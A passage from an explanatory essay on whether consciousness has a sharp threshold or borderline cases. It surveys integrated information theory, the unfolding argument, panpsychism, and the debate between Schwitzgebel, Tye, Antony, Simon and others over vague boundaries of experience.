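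Tononi, who created the theory, accepted the conclusion and went further. In a reply quoted in Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he agreed that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. An XOR gate turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Tononi argued that common sense is a poor test, since it once led people to believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. He preferred to test the theory against established facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects consciousness. The theory can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another.

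He also appealed to the experience of staring at a blank wall. Even then, the viewer is aware of countless locations and of how near each is to the others. Tononi thinks that something physical must account for this structure, and that a grid has the right kind of organisation.

Aaronson answered that a theory of consciousness has to agree with the clear cases, just as a thermometer has to show that boiling water is hotter than ice. He also accused Tononi of a double standard. Nobody can rule out that the cerebellum has its own consciousness, separate from the one a person can report. If Tononi may still treat its lack of consciousness as obvious, Aaronson may do the same for a grid of gates.

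This objection seems right about the evidence. The theory's successes come from the brains of people who can report what they experience, which a grid can't do. But Aaronson's argument counts against Φ as a measure of consciousness more than against a low threshold. He notes that Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates in a square grid, but stays tiny in a single line of gates, however long. He finds it odd that going from a line to a grid should "light the spark of Mind". But an engineer could widen the line one row at a time, and Φ would rise gradually, roughly in proportion to the width.

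### The unfolding argument

A different objection applies to any threshold placed at feedback. Suppose the two-neuron loop controls a lamp that lights whenever B fires. After a touch at step 0, the lamp lights at steps 2, 4 and 6. A row of six neurons, each sending signals only to the next, would light the lamp at the same steps if the second, fourth and sixth were wired to it. The row has no feedback, but for six steps nobody watching the lamp could tell it from the loop. A row of twelve neurons wired the same way would match the loop for twelve steps.

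Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, built a general argument on this trick:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on what people report about their experiences.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feedforward network that turns the same inputs into the same outputs.
3. If two systems have the same inputs and outputs, no experiment can distinguish them without looking inside.
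4. Looking inside doesn't help, because scientists don't know in advance which kinds of brain activity are conscious.
5. So if feedforward copies can be conscious, theories that require feedback are false, and if they can't be, no experiment could show it.

They imagine a patient whose sound-processing areas have been replaced by a feedforward implant. It sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain as the old tissue, so the patient still says they enjoy the sound of rain. If hearing requires feedback, the patient hears nothing and will never report the loss. A surgeon could also replace the loops one at a time. On a strict feedback theory, the experience of sound would have to end by the time the last loop was gone, but the patient's reports would not show when it ended.

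Supporters of integrated information theory had already noticed that such pairs exist. Oizumi and colleagues built a conscious network and an unconscious feedforward one that behaved identically over several time steps. They concluded that behaviour is an unreliable guide to consciousness, and that scientists must study how a system works inside.

The unfolding argument weakens the case for putting the threshold at feedback, because Lamme's evidence comes from experiments whose results a feedforward brain would reproduce. It doesn't prove that a feedforward copy would be conscious. Doerig and colleagues also offer another explanation for Lamme's evidence. Feedforward networks usually need many more neurons to do the same job, so a brain that has to fit inside a skull will use feedback whether or not feedback has anything to do with experience.

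Albantakis (2025), one of the Φ theorists, replies in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that the argument leaves out first-person experience. Healthy adults know that there are experiences behind their own reports, and scientists can use this to test a theory before extending it to stranger systems. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but a person with the implant would say with equal confidence that there are experiences behind their reports.

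Global workspace theory escapes the argument if broadcasting is defined purely by function, because a feedforward network can copy information from layer to layer and make it available to other processes along the way. But Albantakis argues that an enormous table listing the right output for every input would also have the right function, and that supporters of the theory would have to explain which outputs show that such a table contains a workspace.

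### From circuits to electrons

If two neurons are enough for feedback, perhaps neurons aren't needed at all. St Jules (2020), in *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, argued that the physical conditions in the leading theories can't exclude consciousness throughout nature without drawing arbitrary lines. The argument takes the conditions apart one by one:

- Global feedback is just local feedback in a larger system, since "global" means nothing until someone specifies which system it refers to.
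- Feedback itself is a feedforward process spread over time. "A makes B fire, which makes A fire again" describes three events in a row, and it shouldn't matter that the first and third occur in the same neuron.
- Even if it does matter, feedback is everywhere, because an electron affects other particles, which affect it in turn.
- If one thing causes another, the effect carries some information about its cause and about what the cause will do next. A weak form of higher-order monitoring is therefore everywhere too.

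St Jules withdrew parts of this in a note added in October 2022. St Jules wrote that the post had stretched some theories too far, particularly global workspace theory, which is better read as an account of what accompanies consciousness in human brains, and that it had perhaps also misread most of the higher-order theories. St Jules still counted it against a theory if it doesn't cover other systems.

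Brian Tomasik asked in the comments whether the argument commits the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. Even if a conscious feedback process consists of feedforward steps, it doesn't follow that the steps are conscious. Tomasik compared this to a table made by resting a wooden top on four legs, which many people would say differs in kind from any of the five pieces of wood. St Jules replied that there is no good place to draw a line, so the difference is probably one of degree, although a completely isolated electron might lack consciousness.

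Tomasik's worry seems justified. The lack of a sharp line doesn't imply that the feature is present in even the simplest systems. A man with three hairs has some hair, but he is bald. Similarly, an electron may have a trace of feedback without being even slightly conscious.

### Whether a minimum size is principled

A theorist can avoid concluding that electrons and photodiodes are conscious by requiring a minimum, such as a certain number of neurons or level of complexity. Albantakis calls such requirements unscientific if they explain nothing further and serve only to avoid an uncomfortable result. On this view, any theory that gives general conditions for consciousness implies that some simplest system meets them, and its supporters should accept that system as conscious.

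The criticism applies most directly to global workspace theory. Albantakis notes that two outer neurons connected to a small feedback network seem to satisfy the theory's functional description, yet its supporters generally deny that such networks are conscious. In the statement published by Mudrik and colleagues, Dehaene says ignition produces activity that stays stable for about 100 to 200 milliseconds across widely spread neurons. These figures describe brains, and anyone who used them as a minimum for every possible system would need to explain why 90 milliseconds isn't enough.

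There can be a good reason to set a minimum size for a workspace network. A workspace can reduce the number of connections needed between specialised modules. If every module sends signals directly to every other, *n* modules need *n*(*n* − 1) one-way connections. If each module only exchanges signals with a central workspace, they need 2*n*. With two modules, the workspace needs four connections instead of two. With three modules the numbers are equal, and with four the workspace needs eight connections instead of twelve. It would be fair to say that a workspace has no point in a network with fewer than four modules. But each module could be a single neuron, so very small networks could still meet this minimum.

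*Toy Models of Top Down Causation* (2020) gives a reason to expect a low minimum for consciousness if consciousness depends on a basic law of physics. Brains seem too complex to be the simplest things such a law would apply to, so it would more likely apply to some systems larger than particles but smaller than brains.

Supporters of a sharp threshold can therefore use feedback or a Φ above zero to draw an exact line, but only among circuits that almost everyone thinks are unconscious. A line at the level of worms or insects fits ordinary judgement better, but it depends on features such as wide broadcasting, which increase gradually and suggest no exact cut-off.

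Workspace theorists could give up the exact cut-off and hold that four neurons definitely lack the relevant kind of workspace, that a human brain definitely has it, and that for some networks in between there is no fact of the matter. Albantakis rejects this view, arguing that although existing criteria may leave infants and patients with severe brain damage in a grey zone, for each of them "it either feels like something to be that system or it does not".

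## The argument for an indeterminate middle

Schwitzgebel argues that some systems are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. He tries to show that almost every theory of consciousness that scientists take seriously leads to such borderline cases, and that the ways of avoiding them are worse than accepting them.

He names the four possible views of the line from doorbell to person as follows:

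- **Eliminativism:** nothing is conscious, perhaps because the concept of consciousness includes false assumptions, such as that experience is immaterial.
- **Panpsychism:** everything is conscious, including sponges, computers and single electrons.
- **Saltation:** there is an exact line. One species of toad might have just enough of whatever consciousness requires, while a nearly identical species has slightly too little.
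- **Indeterminacy:** there are borderline cases. Among living animals these might be only jellyfish and their close relatives, or everything from jellyfish to lizards.

One of the four views must be true. In place of eliminativism, an earlier version, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel 2021), listed the view that only humans are definitely conscious. That view doesn't avoid the problem, because humans evolved from earlier species. If there is an exact line, it might fall between *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*.

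### Why the extreme views don't end the dispute

Schwitzgebel argues that most people who accept eliminativism or panpsychism still have to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases. Both views are hard to believe, but he doesn't reject them for that reason, since he thinks the truth about consciousness must be strange in some way.

Suppose every electron is conscious. A panpsychist then has to decide whether a pair of electrons is a conscious system too, even if one is in someone's thumb and the other is on the Moon. If every combination counts, the number of conscious systems is absurdly large. Given three particles A, B and C, particle A belongs to four combinations: A alone, AB, AC and ABC. Each extra particle doubles that number, so with ten particles, A belongs to 512 combinations. The observable universe contains about 10^80 particles, and Schwitzgebel estimates that each would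 belong to roughly 10^(10^79) conscious systems.

Most panpsychists prefer to say that a brain is a conscious system and the combination of a thumb and the Moon isn't. But if someone scattered a brain across space one particle at a time, the panpsychist would have to say whether its particles stop forming a conscious system at an exact point.

Eliminativists face a similar choice. Even if phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, something distinguishes a person who is awake from a stone. Schwitzgebel uses "quasi-consciousness" for whatever scientifically acceptable property is present in the cases that philosophers usually consider clearly conscious and absent in those they consider clearly not. Some systems have this property and others lack it, so its boundary must be either sharp or vague. This is a fair reply to most eliminativists, but it makes the conclusion less surprising. People find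 it hard to accept that experience itself could have fuzzy edges, but few would object to a useful psychological category that has them.

### Theories that depend on having enough of something

Schwitzgebel begins his case against a sharp line by claiming that most naturalistic theories, which treat consciousness as part of the natural world, base it on something that comes in degrees. On Daniel Dennett's "fame in the brain" theory, for example, a state is conscious if enough other processes, such as working memory, speech and planning, can use it. The theory does not determine exactly how many processes must be able to use it, or for how long.

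Global workspace theory also depends on the sharing of information. Dehaene holds that broadcasts in the human brain typically start suddenly, but Schwitzgebel notes that measured brain responses are sometimes intermediate. Jellyfish and snails are harder cases, because they use nerve signals to coordinate movements of the whole body and it is unclear whether this is enough of a workspace.

Schwitzgebel argues in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that partial broadcasts could be common in artificial systems. In Dehaene's version of the theory, information normally becomes available either to all the processes that draw on the workspace or to none. If conscious machines are possible at all, engineers needn't build them that way. A robot might send information about walking to one area and information about speech to another, with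 few links between the two. Ignition could also stop partway, so that only some processes received the information. Schwitzgebel suggests that the human brain may keep such cases rare, just as the design of a basketball hoop rarely leaves doubt about whether the ball went in.

Other theorists look for a general ability, such as flexible learning. One candidate is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two events separated by a gap, such as a tone and a puff of air half a second later. Schwitzgebel asks how long a gap the animal must be able to handle, and with which senses. Any exact answer, such as half a second, would seem arbitrary. Another proposal requires a stable representation of the body in its surroundings, which the animal uses to match its needs with its opportunities. Such a representation can be more or less stable and useful.

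Schwitzgebel says less about self-representation and feedback, which he includes in a list of graded features. Self-representation easily fits the list, since a creature can represent more or fewer facts about itself. Feedback fits only if a theory requires a certain amount of it, because adding a single connection can take a circuit from no feedback to some. He explicitly exempts integrated information theory, which has exact boundaries.

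Tye (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, uses numbers to illustrate the general problem. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch linked consciousness to neurons that fire in rhythm about 40 times a second. A rate of 40.0001 is as good a candidate as 40.00001, and consciousness can't be identical to both. The theory therefore has to identify consciousness with a rate of roughly 40, and "roughly 40" has borderline cases.

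### A perfectly sharp phase transition

One reply is that gradual causes often have sudden effects. A wooden beam bends slightly more with each added kilogram and then snaps. Similarly, a workspace might grow one connection at a time without producing any experience until the last crucial connection is in place. Schwitzgebel calls this the Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View. But a snapping beam passes through intermediate states, as freezing water does, so its transition isn't perfectly sharp. If there can't be even a millisecond of borderline consciousness, then the transition to consciousness must be sharper than the transitions in the brain processes that produce it, unless those processes depend on quantum jumps.

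Schwitzgebel presents the view with a dilemma. When a beam breaks, many things change together. There is a loud crack, the load falls, and one end can now move without the other. If the start of consciousness is an equally large event, then memory, attention and brain activity should also change together. He argues that the evidence doesn't show this happening every time:

- **Sleep:** waking up is fairly abrupt, but dreamers are already conscious. The start of REM sleep, the stage with the longest and most story-like dreams, isn't the line either, because people often report dreams from other stages.
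- **Anaesthesia:** some patients seem to have experiences under general anaesthetic, and the brain networks involved don't all change at the same moment.
- **Development:** nobody has found a moment at which a fetus or infant suddenly changes in all the relevant ways.
- **Other animals:** their abilities form something close to a continuum, with no obvious gap between two groups.

The other possibility is that consciousness switches on while almost nothing else changes. That would fit the evidence, but Schwitzgebel gives three reasons to reject it. First, if consciousness is the sharing of information, for example, it can't change completely while the sharing hardly changes. Second, scientists couldn't detect the switch, because they detect consciousness through reports, behaviour and brain activity. Third, consciousness would have almost no effect on what anyone does or thinks, although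 most people believe it matters a great deal.

The evidence from sleep and anaesthesia is weaker than the rest of this argument. It shows that some obvious transitions aren't the start of consciousness, but not that consciousness starts gradually. Schwitzgebel admits that someone could still divide every stage of sleep into definitely conscious and definitely unconscious moments. However, he has much less to prove than his opponents, because he needs only one borderline case. Consciousness could switch on suddenly in nearly every other case, as it may in adult human brains, and his conclusion would still hold.

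### The luminous penny

A defender of a sharp line can avoid the dilemma by holding that the first step into consciousness is tiny. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, after a comparison between having consciousness and having money. In an example he credits to Charles Siewert, someone's visual field shrinks until only a small grey dot remains, and then the dot disappears. The difference between the dot and nothing is absolute, but losing so little experience would barely affect behaviour. On this view, a person is a millionaire in consciousness, while a sea anemone might have the equivalent of $1.50, perhaps a barely felt urge to pull away from something harmful.

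It is hard to find an animal that would have only a minimal amount of experience. A lizard has good vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a dot. If it is conscious but has no visual experience, it is hard to say what it does experience. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, whose senses also provide more than minimal detail. The philosopher David Chalmers followed this reasoning down to the thermostat, which distinguishes only between "too cold" and "okay". Supporters of the view must either accept something close to panpsychism or believe that some animal has rich senses but only minimal experience.

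Theories that require self-representation have a similar problem. The minimally conscious creature would need exactly one very simple representation of itself, such as "I exist". Henry Shevlin suggested to Schwitzgebel a compromise in which the first experience is a "luminous nickel", poor but richer than a dot. Schwitzgebel replies that the compromise inherits the problems of both views, though perhaps in a milder form.

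His argument assumes that an animal's experience is about as detailed as its senses. This is questionable because people process a lot of sensory information without experiencing it, including the information they use to balance. A lizard could use a detailed image to catch flies and experience only a tiny part of it. A supporter of the luminous penny would still need to explain why that part would be so small.

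### Whether a graded basis guarantees borderline cases

A smooth scale can have an exact line on it that nobody chose. Suppose that each active neuron in a large network makes *R* others fire on average. If *R* is below 1, any burst of activity eventually dies out. If *R* is above 1 and the network is unlimited, a burst can continue for ever, so the line falls at exactly 1. Since ignition is a self-sustaining burst of activity, a workspace theorist might hope to find a sharp threshold for consciousness here.

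But the behaviour of a real network changes smoothly as *R* passes 1. When *R* is 0.99, a burst that begins with one neuron involves 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, firings on average. When *R* is 1.01, about 98% of such bursts still die out, if the number of neurons that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for random counts. A real brain has a limited number of neurons, so no burst can grow for ever, and the exact line exists only in the idealised calculation.

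Similarly, physicists define a sharp freezing point for an idealised, infinitely large sample of water, but a cluster of a few dozen molecules changes from solid to liquid over a range of temperatures. These examples suggest that an exact threshold in a theory isn't enough to give a sharp threshold for consciousness. The finite, messy system that the theory describes must also have an exact threshold.

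The step from a graded basis to borderline cases is therefore better treated as a reasonable default than as a proof. Schwitzgebel says we should expect borderline cases wherever a series of tiny steps leads from the absence of consciousness to its presence, unless there is evidence of abrupt changes at the points where consciousness would begin. A basic law that tied experience to an exact physical quantity would defeat this default. In *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), he says this kind of argument is about as strong as ordinary materialism, the view that consciousness depends on physical processes and isn't present in all matter. The argument has little force against someone who rejects that view.

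### Exact edges that nobody can find

Epistemicists, who think that even "bald" has an exact edge, question the comparison with baldness itself. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, sums up their position as the claim that vagueness is a matter of ignorance. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, argued that denying it leads to a contradiction:

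1. Suppose that "Jack is bald" is neither true nor false.
2. The sentence is true if and only if Jack is bald, and false if and only if Jack is not bald.
3. Since the sentence isn't true, Jack is not bald.
4. Since the sentence isn't false, it is not the case that Jack is not bald.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 must be wrong.

The same reasoning applies to "this snail is conscious". A common response, supervaluationism, is to consider every acceptable way of making a vague word precise and call a sentence definitely true if it is true on all of them. "Jack is bald" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. "There is a smallest number of hairs that makes a man not bald" is true on all of them, but the number varies, so no particular number is definitely the right one. Supervaluationists who equate truth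 with definite truth reject step 2, because a sentence about a borderline case can then fail to be true without its opposite being true.

Williamson also explained why nobody can find the edges. The edge of "bald" depends on how millions of speakers use the word, and slightly different usage would have put it somewhere else. Someone who correctly calls a man near the edge bald would probably have said the same if the edge had shifted enough to make him not bald. The judgement is therefore correct by luck, which isn't enough for knowledge.

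If epistemicism is right, one system on the line from doorbell to person is the first conscious one, and the conclusion of the continuity argument is false. But this would disappoint most believers in a sharp threshold. Baldness would have a sharp threshold too, and nothing special happens to a man's head when he gains the one hair that makes him no longer bald. Schwitzgebel imagines a series of properties, consciousness-1, consciousness-2 and so on, each of which requires a slightly larger workspace, and supposes that exactly one of them is real consciousness. Unless something important changes at that size, consciousness is like baldness, and nobody has any reason to care about that property more than the ones next to it.

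People treat consciousness and baldness differently in one respect. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, points out that people expect science to discover whether an octopus is conscious, but nobody expects it to discover how many hairs a man needs to not be bald. This expectation shows that people believe there is a fact to find, but it is weaker evidence that there is one, because they would also expect an answer if they had failed to notice that their concept of consciousness was vague.

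### Vagueness in the concept or in the experience

In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau defends a different kind of indeterminacy. He imagines a "silicon doppelganger", a being organised exactly like a person but made of silicon. When a pin pricks a person, a carbon-based physical process and a pattern of organisation occur together. In the doppelganger, only the pattern occurs. The doppelganger therefore feels pain if pain is the pattern, but not if pain is the physical process. Asking it won't help, because its organisation guarantees that it will say "I am in pain" either way.

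Papineau concludes that there is no hidden fact to discover. People learned the concept of pain from human cases, in which the two properties always go together, so nothing determined which one the concept refers to. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Ned Block. Suppose a community has a word for whale oil, and traders introduce a petroleum product that looks and works the same. If nobody had ever had to decide whether the word meant a substance from whales or anything with that appearance and use, the question of whether the new product is whale oil has no answer. Papineau thinks the same is true of the general concept of consciousness. He attributes the feeling that there must be a further fact to a natural but mistaken habit of thinking of experience as separate from the material world.

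He therefore finds baldness an imperfect comparison, because "bald" is vague about where to divide a scale and "pain" is vague about which property it refers to. He also thinks nothing about the doppelganger itself is indefinite. It definitely feels however it feels, and the only open question is whether its state is similar enough to human pain for the word to apply. Some insist that consciousness, like a light, must be either on or off. He replies that cats, slugs, plants and stones all have their own ways of existing, and he sees no reason why the phrase "like something to be" should divide them exactly.

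Papineau's kind of vagueness would have a different effect on the continuity argument. Suppose "conscious" could refer to either of two properties, one beginning at exactly step 4,000 of the series and the other at exactly step 6,000. Every system between those steps is a borderline case, because it is conscious in one sense of the word and not in the other. The series then has an indeterminate middle with exact edges, and neither property is vague. The edges would be blurred only if at least one of the properties had a graded basis.

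Schwitzgebel doubts that there is much vagueness of Papineau's kind. He thinks that examples such as pains and visual sensations share one obvious property, and that "conscious" refers to it. On his view, only the boundary of that property is vague. But he adds that his argument would still hold if Papineau were right, as long as each property the word might refer to has its own borderline cases.

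Chalmers argued that silicon beings can be conscious by imagining a gradual version of the doppelganger, in which chips replace a person's neurons one at a time without changing how the brain is organised. It seems implausible that experience would vanish at a single replacement, or fade while the person still reported vivid colours, so Chalmers concluded that it would remain. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, rejects this reasoning, partly on the assumption that consciousness has vague boundaries. If Mogensen is right, an indeterminate middle weakens one of the main arguments that consciousness doesn't depend on what a brain is made of.

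Tye's earlier view was closer to Schwitzgebel's. *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* discusses his example of a tone that slowly fades into silence. At some point it seems neither definitely true nor definitely false that the listener is hearing it. This would be vagueness in the experience, because the question is whether a sensation is present at all. Even if the example works, it shows only that a particular sensation can be borderline, because the listener is clearly conscious throughout.

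Tye has since withdrawn the example. He now thinks that people can hear silence, so the listener has some auditory experience throughout, and only what the listener hears is unclear. Tye still accepts that every plausible physical basis for consciousness has borderline cases. But he can't conceive of a borderline case of consciousness itself, and he now believes there are none. He concludes that consciousness must be a basic feature of matter that didn't emerge from anything else. Schwitzgebel starts from the same claim about the physical basis and concludes that some cases of consciousness are borderline, whether or not anyone can imagine them.

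## The argument that experience is all or nothing

Like Tye, many philosophers cannot conceive of a borderline case of consciousness. They include David Chalmers, John Searle and Colin McGinn, who disagree about much else. Such philosophers often think of consciousness as a light. A review of Tye's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the light may be dim in some cases, but a dim light is still definitely a light.

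Borderline cases of consciousness are hard to imagine. A garden snail might have some simple experience, or it might have none. If we try to imagine something in between, we imagine either a fainter experience, which is still an experience, or nothing at all. The same happens if we imagine waking from dreamless sleep. In *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel describes the sequence as nothing, nothing, nothing, something, something, something. He grants that the reasoning is appealing, because a half-something seems to be something already, but he rejects the conclusion that consciousness must have a sharp boundary.

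On its own, this shows only what people can imagine. Michael Antony and Simon have tried to turn it into an argument by asking what it takes for a concept or a word to have borderline cases.

### Antony's missing scale

In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Antony lists four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases of anything, and argues that the concept of a conscious state can't meet all of them. Schwitzgebel gives the core of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

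1. Anyone who fully grasps a vague concept can conceive of clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases.
2. To conceive of the borderline cases, a person must be able to picture a series in which some part or property changes gradually, from clear non-cases to clear cases. For "bald", that property is the amount of hair.
3. No part or property can play this role for "conscious state".
4. So nobody can conceive of a borderline conscious state, and the concept is sharp.

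Antony defends the third step with a dilemma. Some ingredients of consciousness, such as having a point of view, already imply consciousness, so they can't lead up to it gradually. Others, such as the number of connections in a brain, do vary gradually, but they aren't part of the concept of consciousness, since materialists and dualists mean the same thing by "conscious" even though they disagree about how experience relates to the brain. A series of ever larger brains therefore doesn't show anyone what a borderline conscious state would be. Antony extends the conclusion to creatures, since a borderline conscious creature would need borderline conscious states.

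Simon agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument is faulty. As Antony words his requirement, it is too easy to meet, because the clear cases, borderline cases and non-cases need only have something in common, and existence would count. If he means that a single scale must explain which cases are borderline, the requirement may be too strict. The philosopher Berit Brogaard has argued that even "bald" would fail it. Simon adds that some complexity might be part of the concept of a conscious being, even if no amount of complexity guarantees consciousness. A scale of complexity would then meet Antony's requirement.

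Antony had already pointed to another difference in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006). People who understand the word "conscious" can imagine that its boundary lies just below humans, near fish, or beyond plants, whereas nobody who understands "child" could think that a 70-year-old might be a borderline child. Antony took this as a sign that the concept of consciousness isn't truly vague, but it could equally be a sign that people don't yet know what consciousness depends on.

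### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon starts from the idea that competent speakers can, in principle, recognise vagueness. If someone asks why a certain shade is a borderline case of orange, we can show them the shade and they will see that it lies between orange and red. Simon calls a description that shows why a case is borderline a positive characterization. The phrase "a borderline case of orange" is not one, because it doesn't show why the shade is borderline.

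His argument also uses zombies, which in philosophy are beings physically identical to people but without any experience. It can be set out in seven steps:

1. Every borderline case of any term has a positive characterization.
2. Zombies are conceivable.
3. So no purely physical description can, by itself, rule out that everything it describes is definitely a zombie.
4. A positive characterization of a borderline case of consciousness would rule this out, because a borderline case isn't definitely a zombie.
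5. So no physical description is a positive characterization of such a case.
6. No other kind of description is one either.
7. So consciousness has no borderline cases.

For the second step, Simon needs only the claim that a complete physical description and the rules for using the word "conscious" aren't enough to work out who is conscious, not the claim that zombies are possible. Materialists can accept this, because two words can refer to the same thing even if nobody could work that out from their meanings.

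If steps 1 to 5 are right, they rule out most of the examples that defenders of borderline cases offer. One is a message that has reached almost enough of the brain to count as broadcast. Another is a brain whose neurons drift further apart while tiny devices keep them connected. Simon thinks neither description would show a competent speaker why the case was borderline.

For the sixth step, Simon works through the remaining candidates. Some are only statements that a case is borderline. Others move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a creature definitely feels either pain or nothing, but there is no fact about which, someone still has to explain how that could be. Still others depend on ignorance. Italians call the state between sleeping and waking *dormiveglia*, but everything people say about it is compatible with experience stopping at an exact moment. Simon admits that he has no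 general way to show that his list is complete.

The first step seems the most doubtful. Simon allows that positive characterizations of borderline consciousness might exist in a vocabulary nobody has developed. If so, there could be borderline cases that nobody can yet explain. Schwitzgebel makes a similar objection to Simon and Antony. In 1500, people had concepts of gold and life that picked out real things in nature. They might have thought that gold shaded gradually into lead and that everything was either alive or not, but the reverse turned out to be closer to the truth. Antony himself suggests that the concept of consciousness may become graded as scientists learn more.

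### What sharpness would cost

If experience really is all or nothing, most theories of it are in trouble. *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* defends a conditional claim. If the concept of a conscious state is sharp and also correct, then common versions of three theories are false: the identity theory, on which consciousness is a state of the brain; functionalism, on which it is a state with a certain role; and dualism, where the dualist links experience to complex physical states. Global workspace theory illustrates why:

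1. Consciousness has no borderline cases.
2. Wide broadcasting of information in a brain has borderline cases.
3. If consciousness were the same thing as wide broadcasting, every borderline case of one would be a borderline case of the other.
4. So consciousness isn't wide broadcasting.

The same reasoning works for any other property with borderline cases, which includes nearly everything that neuroscientists have proposed.

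A functionalist could respond by making the property exact, for example by requiring the brain to broadcast a state to at least 612 out of 1,000 processes. But thresholds of 611 and 613 are equally good candidates, as neighbouring firing rates were for the 40-per-second theory. Simon acknowledges that his argument gives materialists no method for choosing among them. A dualist who ties experience to complex brain states would need a law of nature that specifies an exact threshold, such as 612.

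The argument from sharpness therefore reverses the continuity argument. Someone who is certain that there are no borderline cases can conclude that consciousness doesn't depend on graded physical features in the way Schwitzgebel assumes. Schwitzgebel accepts that his opponents can reason this way. Which argument we should accept depends on whether ordinary materialism or the intuition about the dim light has better support.

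### Schwitzgebel's reply

Schwitzgebel says the intuition rests on an impossible demand. People who ask what a borderline state is like expect an answer such as "hazy" or "faintly warm". Any such answer would describe a definite experience, but a borderline state isn't definitely like anything. He compares this to refusing to accept that a shade is borderline green unless it matches a sample of definite green. Similarly, a filter that showed only the definitely bald people in a crowd would hide any borderline bald people.

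He also denies that borderline consciousness is a contradiction like a four-sided triangle. A child who first hears about imaginary numbers, whose squares are negative, might object that nobody can count 3*i* sheep. That is true, but the mathematics is consistent and physicists use it in quantum mechanics. We can also think of borderline consciousness indirectly, by supposing that something lies between ordinary waking experience and dreamless sleep. Schwitzgebel admits that this is unsatisfying. If scientists knew that one size of workspace was definitely conscious and a smaller size definitely not, they could study the sizes in between, and the idea of borderline consciousness might become familiar.

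This is a good answer to the simple appeal to imagination. People would find borderline states impossible to imagine from the inside even if such states existed, so their failure to imagine them isn't evidence that there are none. Schwitzgebel's reply removes one reason to believe in a sharp boundary, but it doesn't show that the boundary is blurred. He says that his positive case rests on other grounds, such as the graded features of brains. Antony considers a similar reply and makes the same point about what it proves. However, he then repeats that imagining the boundary means imagining what the states near it are like, which is the requirement Schwitzgebel rejects.

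Another objection, which Schwitzgebel credits to a conversation with Ryan McElhaney, doesn't depend on imagining borderline states. Of two definitely bald men, the one with slightly more hair is closer to being a borderline case. But a faint itch and the sound of an orchestra both seem fully conscious, and neither seems closer to being unconscious. Schwitzgebel replies that some vague concepts work like this. Cars, bicycles and buses are all equally vehicles, yet a motor home with its wheels off is a borderline case, and so is a piece of cardboard used as a sled. He also suggests that less vivid or less widely broadcast experiences might be closer to the boundary, but he prefers not to rely on this. The comparison with vehicles seems to be enough, because it shows that a concept can have borderline cases even when all the familiar cases are clear.

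A half-something is already something, but it may be indefinite what kind of thing it is. When builders have half finished a house, there is definitely something on the plot, although it may be indefinite whether it is a house yet. A materialist can say the same about a brain that is waking up. There is definitely a process in the brain, although it may be indefinite whether that process is an experience. Dualists can't give this answer if they think experience is an extra ingredient that is either added to the process or not. The argument from the dim light is therefore much stronger for these dualists than for materialists. Anyone who uses it to refute materialism risks assuming that experience is an extra ingredient, which is what materialists deny.

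### Keeping the sharpness and dropping the threshold

Some philosophers accept that experience is all or nothing and also find it incredible that it should begin at an exact point. They can hold both views if it never begins. Philip Goff put his route to panpsychism in the title of a 2013 paper, "Orthodox property dualism + linguistic theory of vagueness = panpsychism". Property dualists hold that experiences are non-physical properties. According to the linguistic theory, vagueness comes from words and not from the world, because speakers have never chosen between the exact properties that a vague word might refer to. The argument, which Schwitzgebel describes briefly, can be reconstructed like this:

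1. People who attend to their own experiences thereby grasp what consciousness essentially is.
2. If "conscious" were vague, there would be several exact properties that it might refer to.
3. Given the first step, people could discover these properties by reflection alone.
4. They can't, so "conscious" isn't vague.
5. It would be arbitrary for consciousness to begin at one exact point in a series of slightly different systems.
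6. So consciousness must have been there from the start.

Schwitzgebel objects to the third step. Someone may know that the essence of gold is having 79 protons and still not know whether a splitting atom, or a group of protons held unusually far apart, counts as gold. Most materialists would also reject the first step, because they think looking inward doesn't reveal the physical nature of experience.

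Tye, who was once a materialist, reached a related view from the opposite side. In his 2021 book, he tries to reconcile the apparent sharpness of consciousness with the vagueness of every plausible physical basis for it. He posits a second property, consciousness*, which is part of the intrinsic nature of all matter, meaning what matter is in itself and not what it does. This property is sharp, and it has no threshold because every particle has it. In his view, an animal is conscious when matter with this property is arranged in the right way, roughly the way workspace theorists describe.

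Arrangements have borderline cases, however, so on Schwitzgebel's reading of the book it can still be indefinite whether an animal is conscious. This is an odd result for a theory that Tye adopted because borderline consciousness seemed inconceivable. Schwitzgebel objects that Tye gives every particle a new basic property, and that Tye accepts the conceivability test that Antony and Simon could use against Tye's own borderline animals. By 2023 Tye denied that consciousness has borderline cases, which removes the inconsistency but leaves the extra property.

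Simon makes an exception for Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, and that consciousness depends on matter's intrinsic nature. If this view is right, and people came to understand that nature, they might be able to describe borderline cases of consciousness in positive terms. Tye adopted a view of this type to preserve the claim that consciousness is sharp, but Simon thinks it is the only type of view on which consciousness might turn out to be vague.

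### How simple minds would combine

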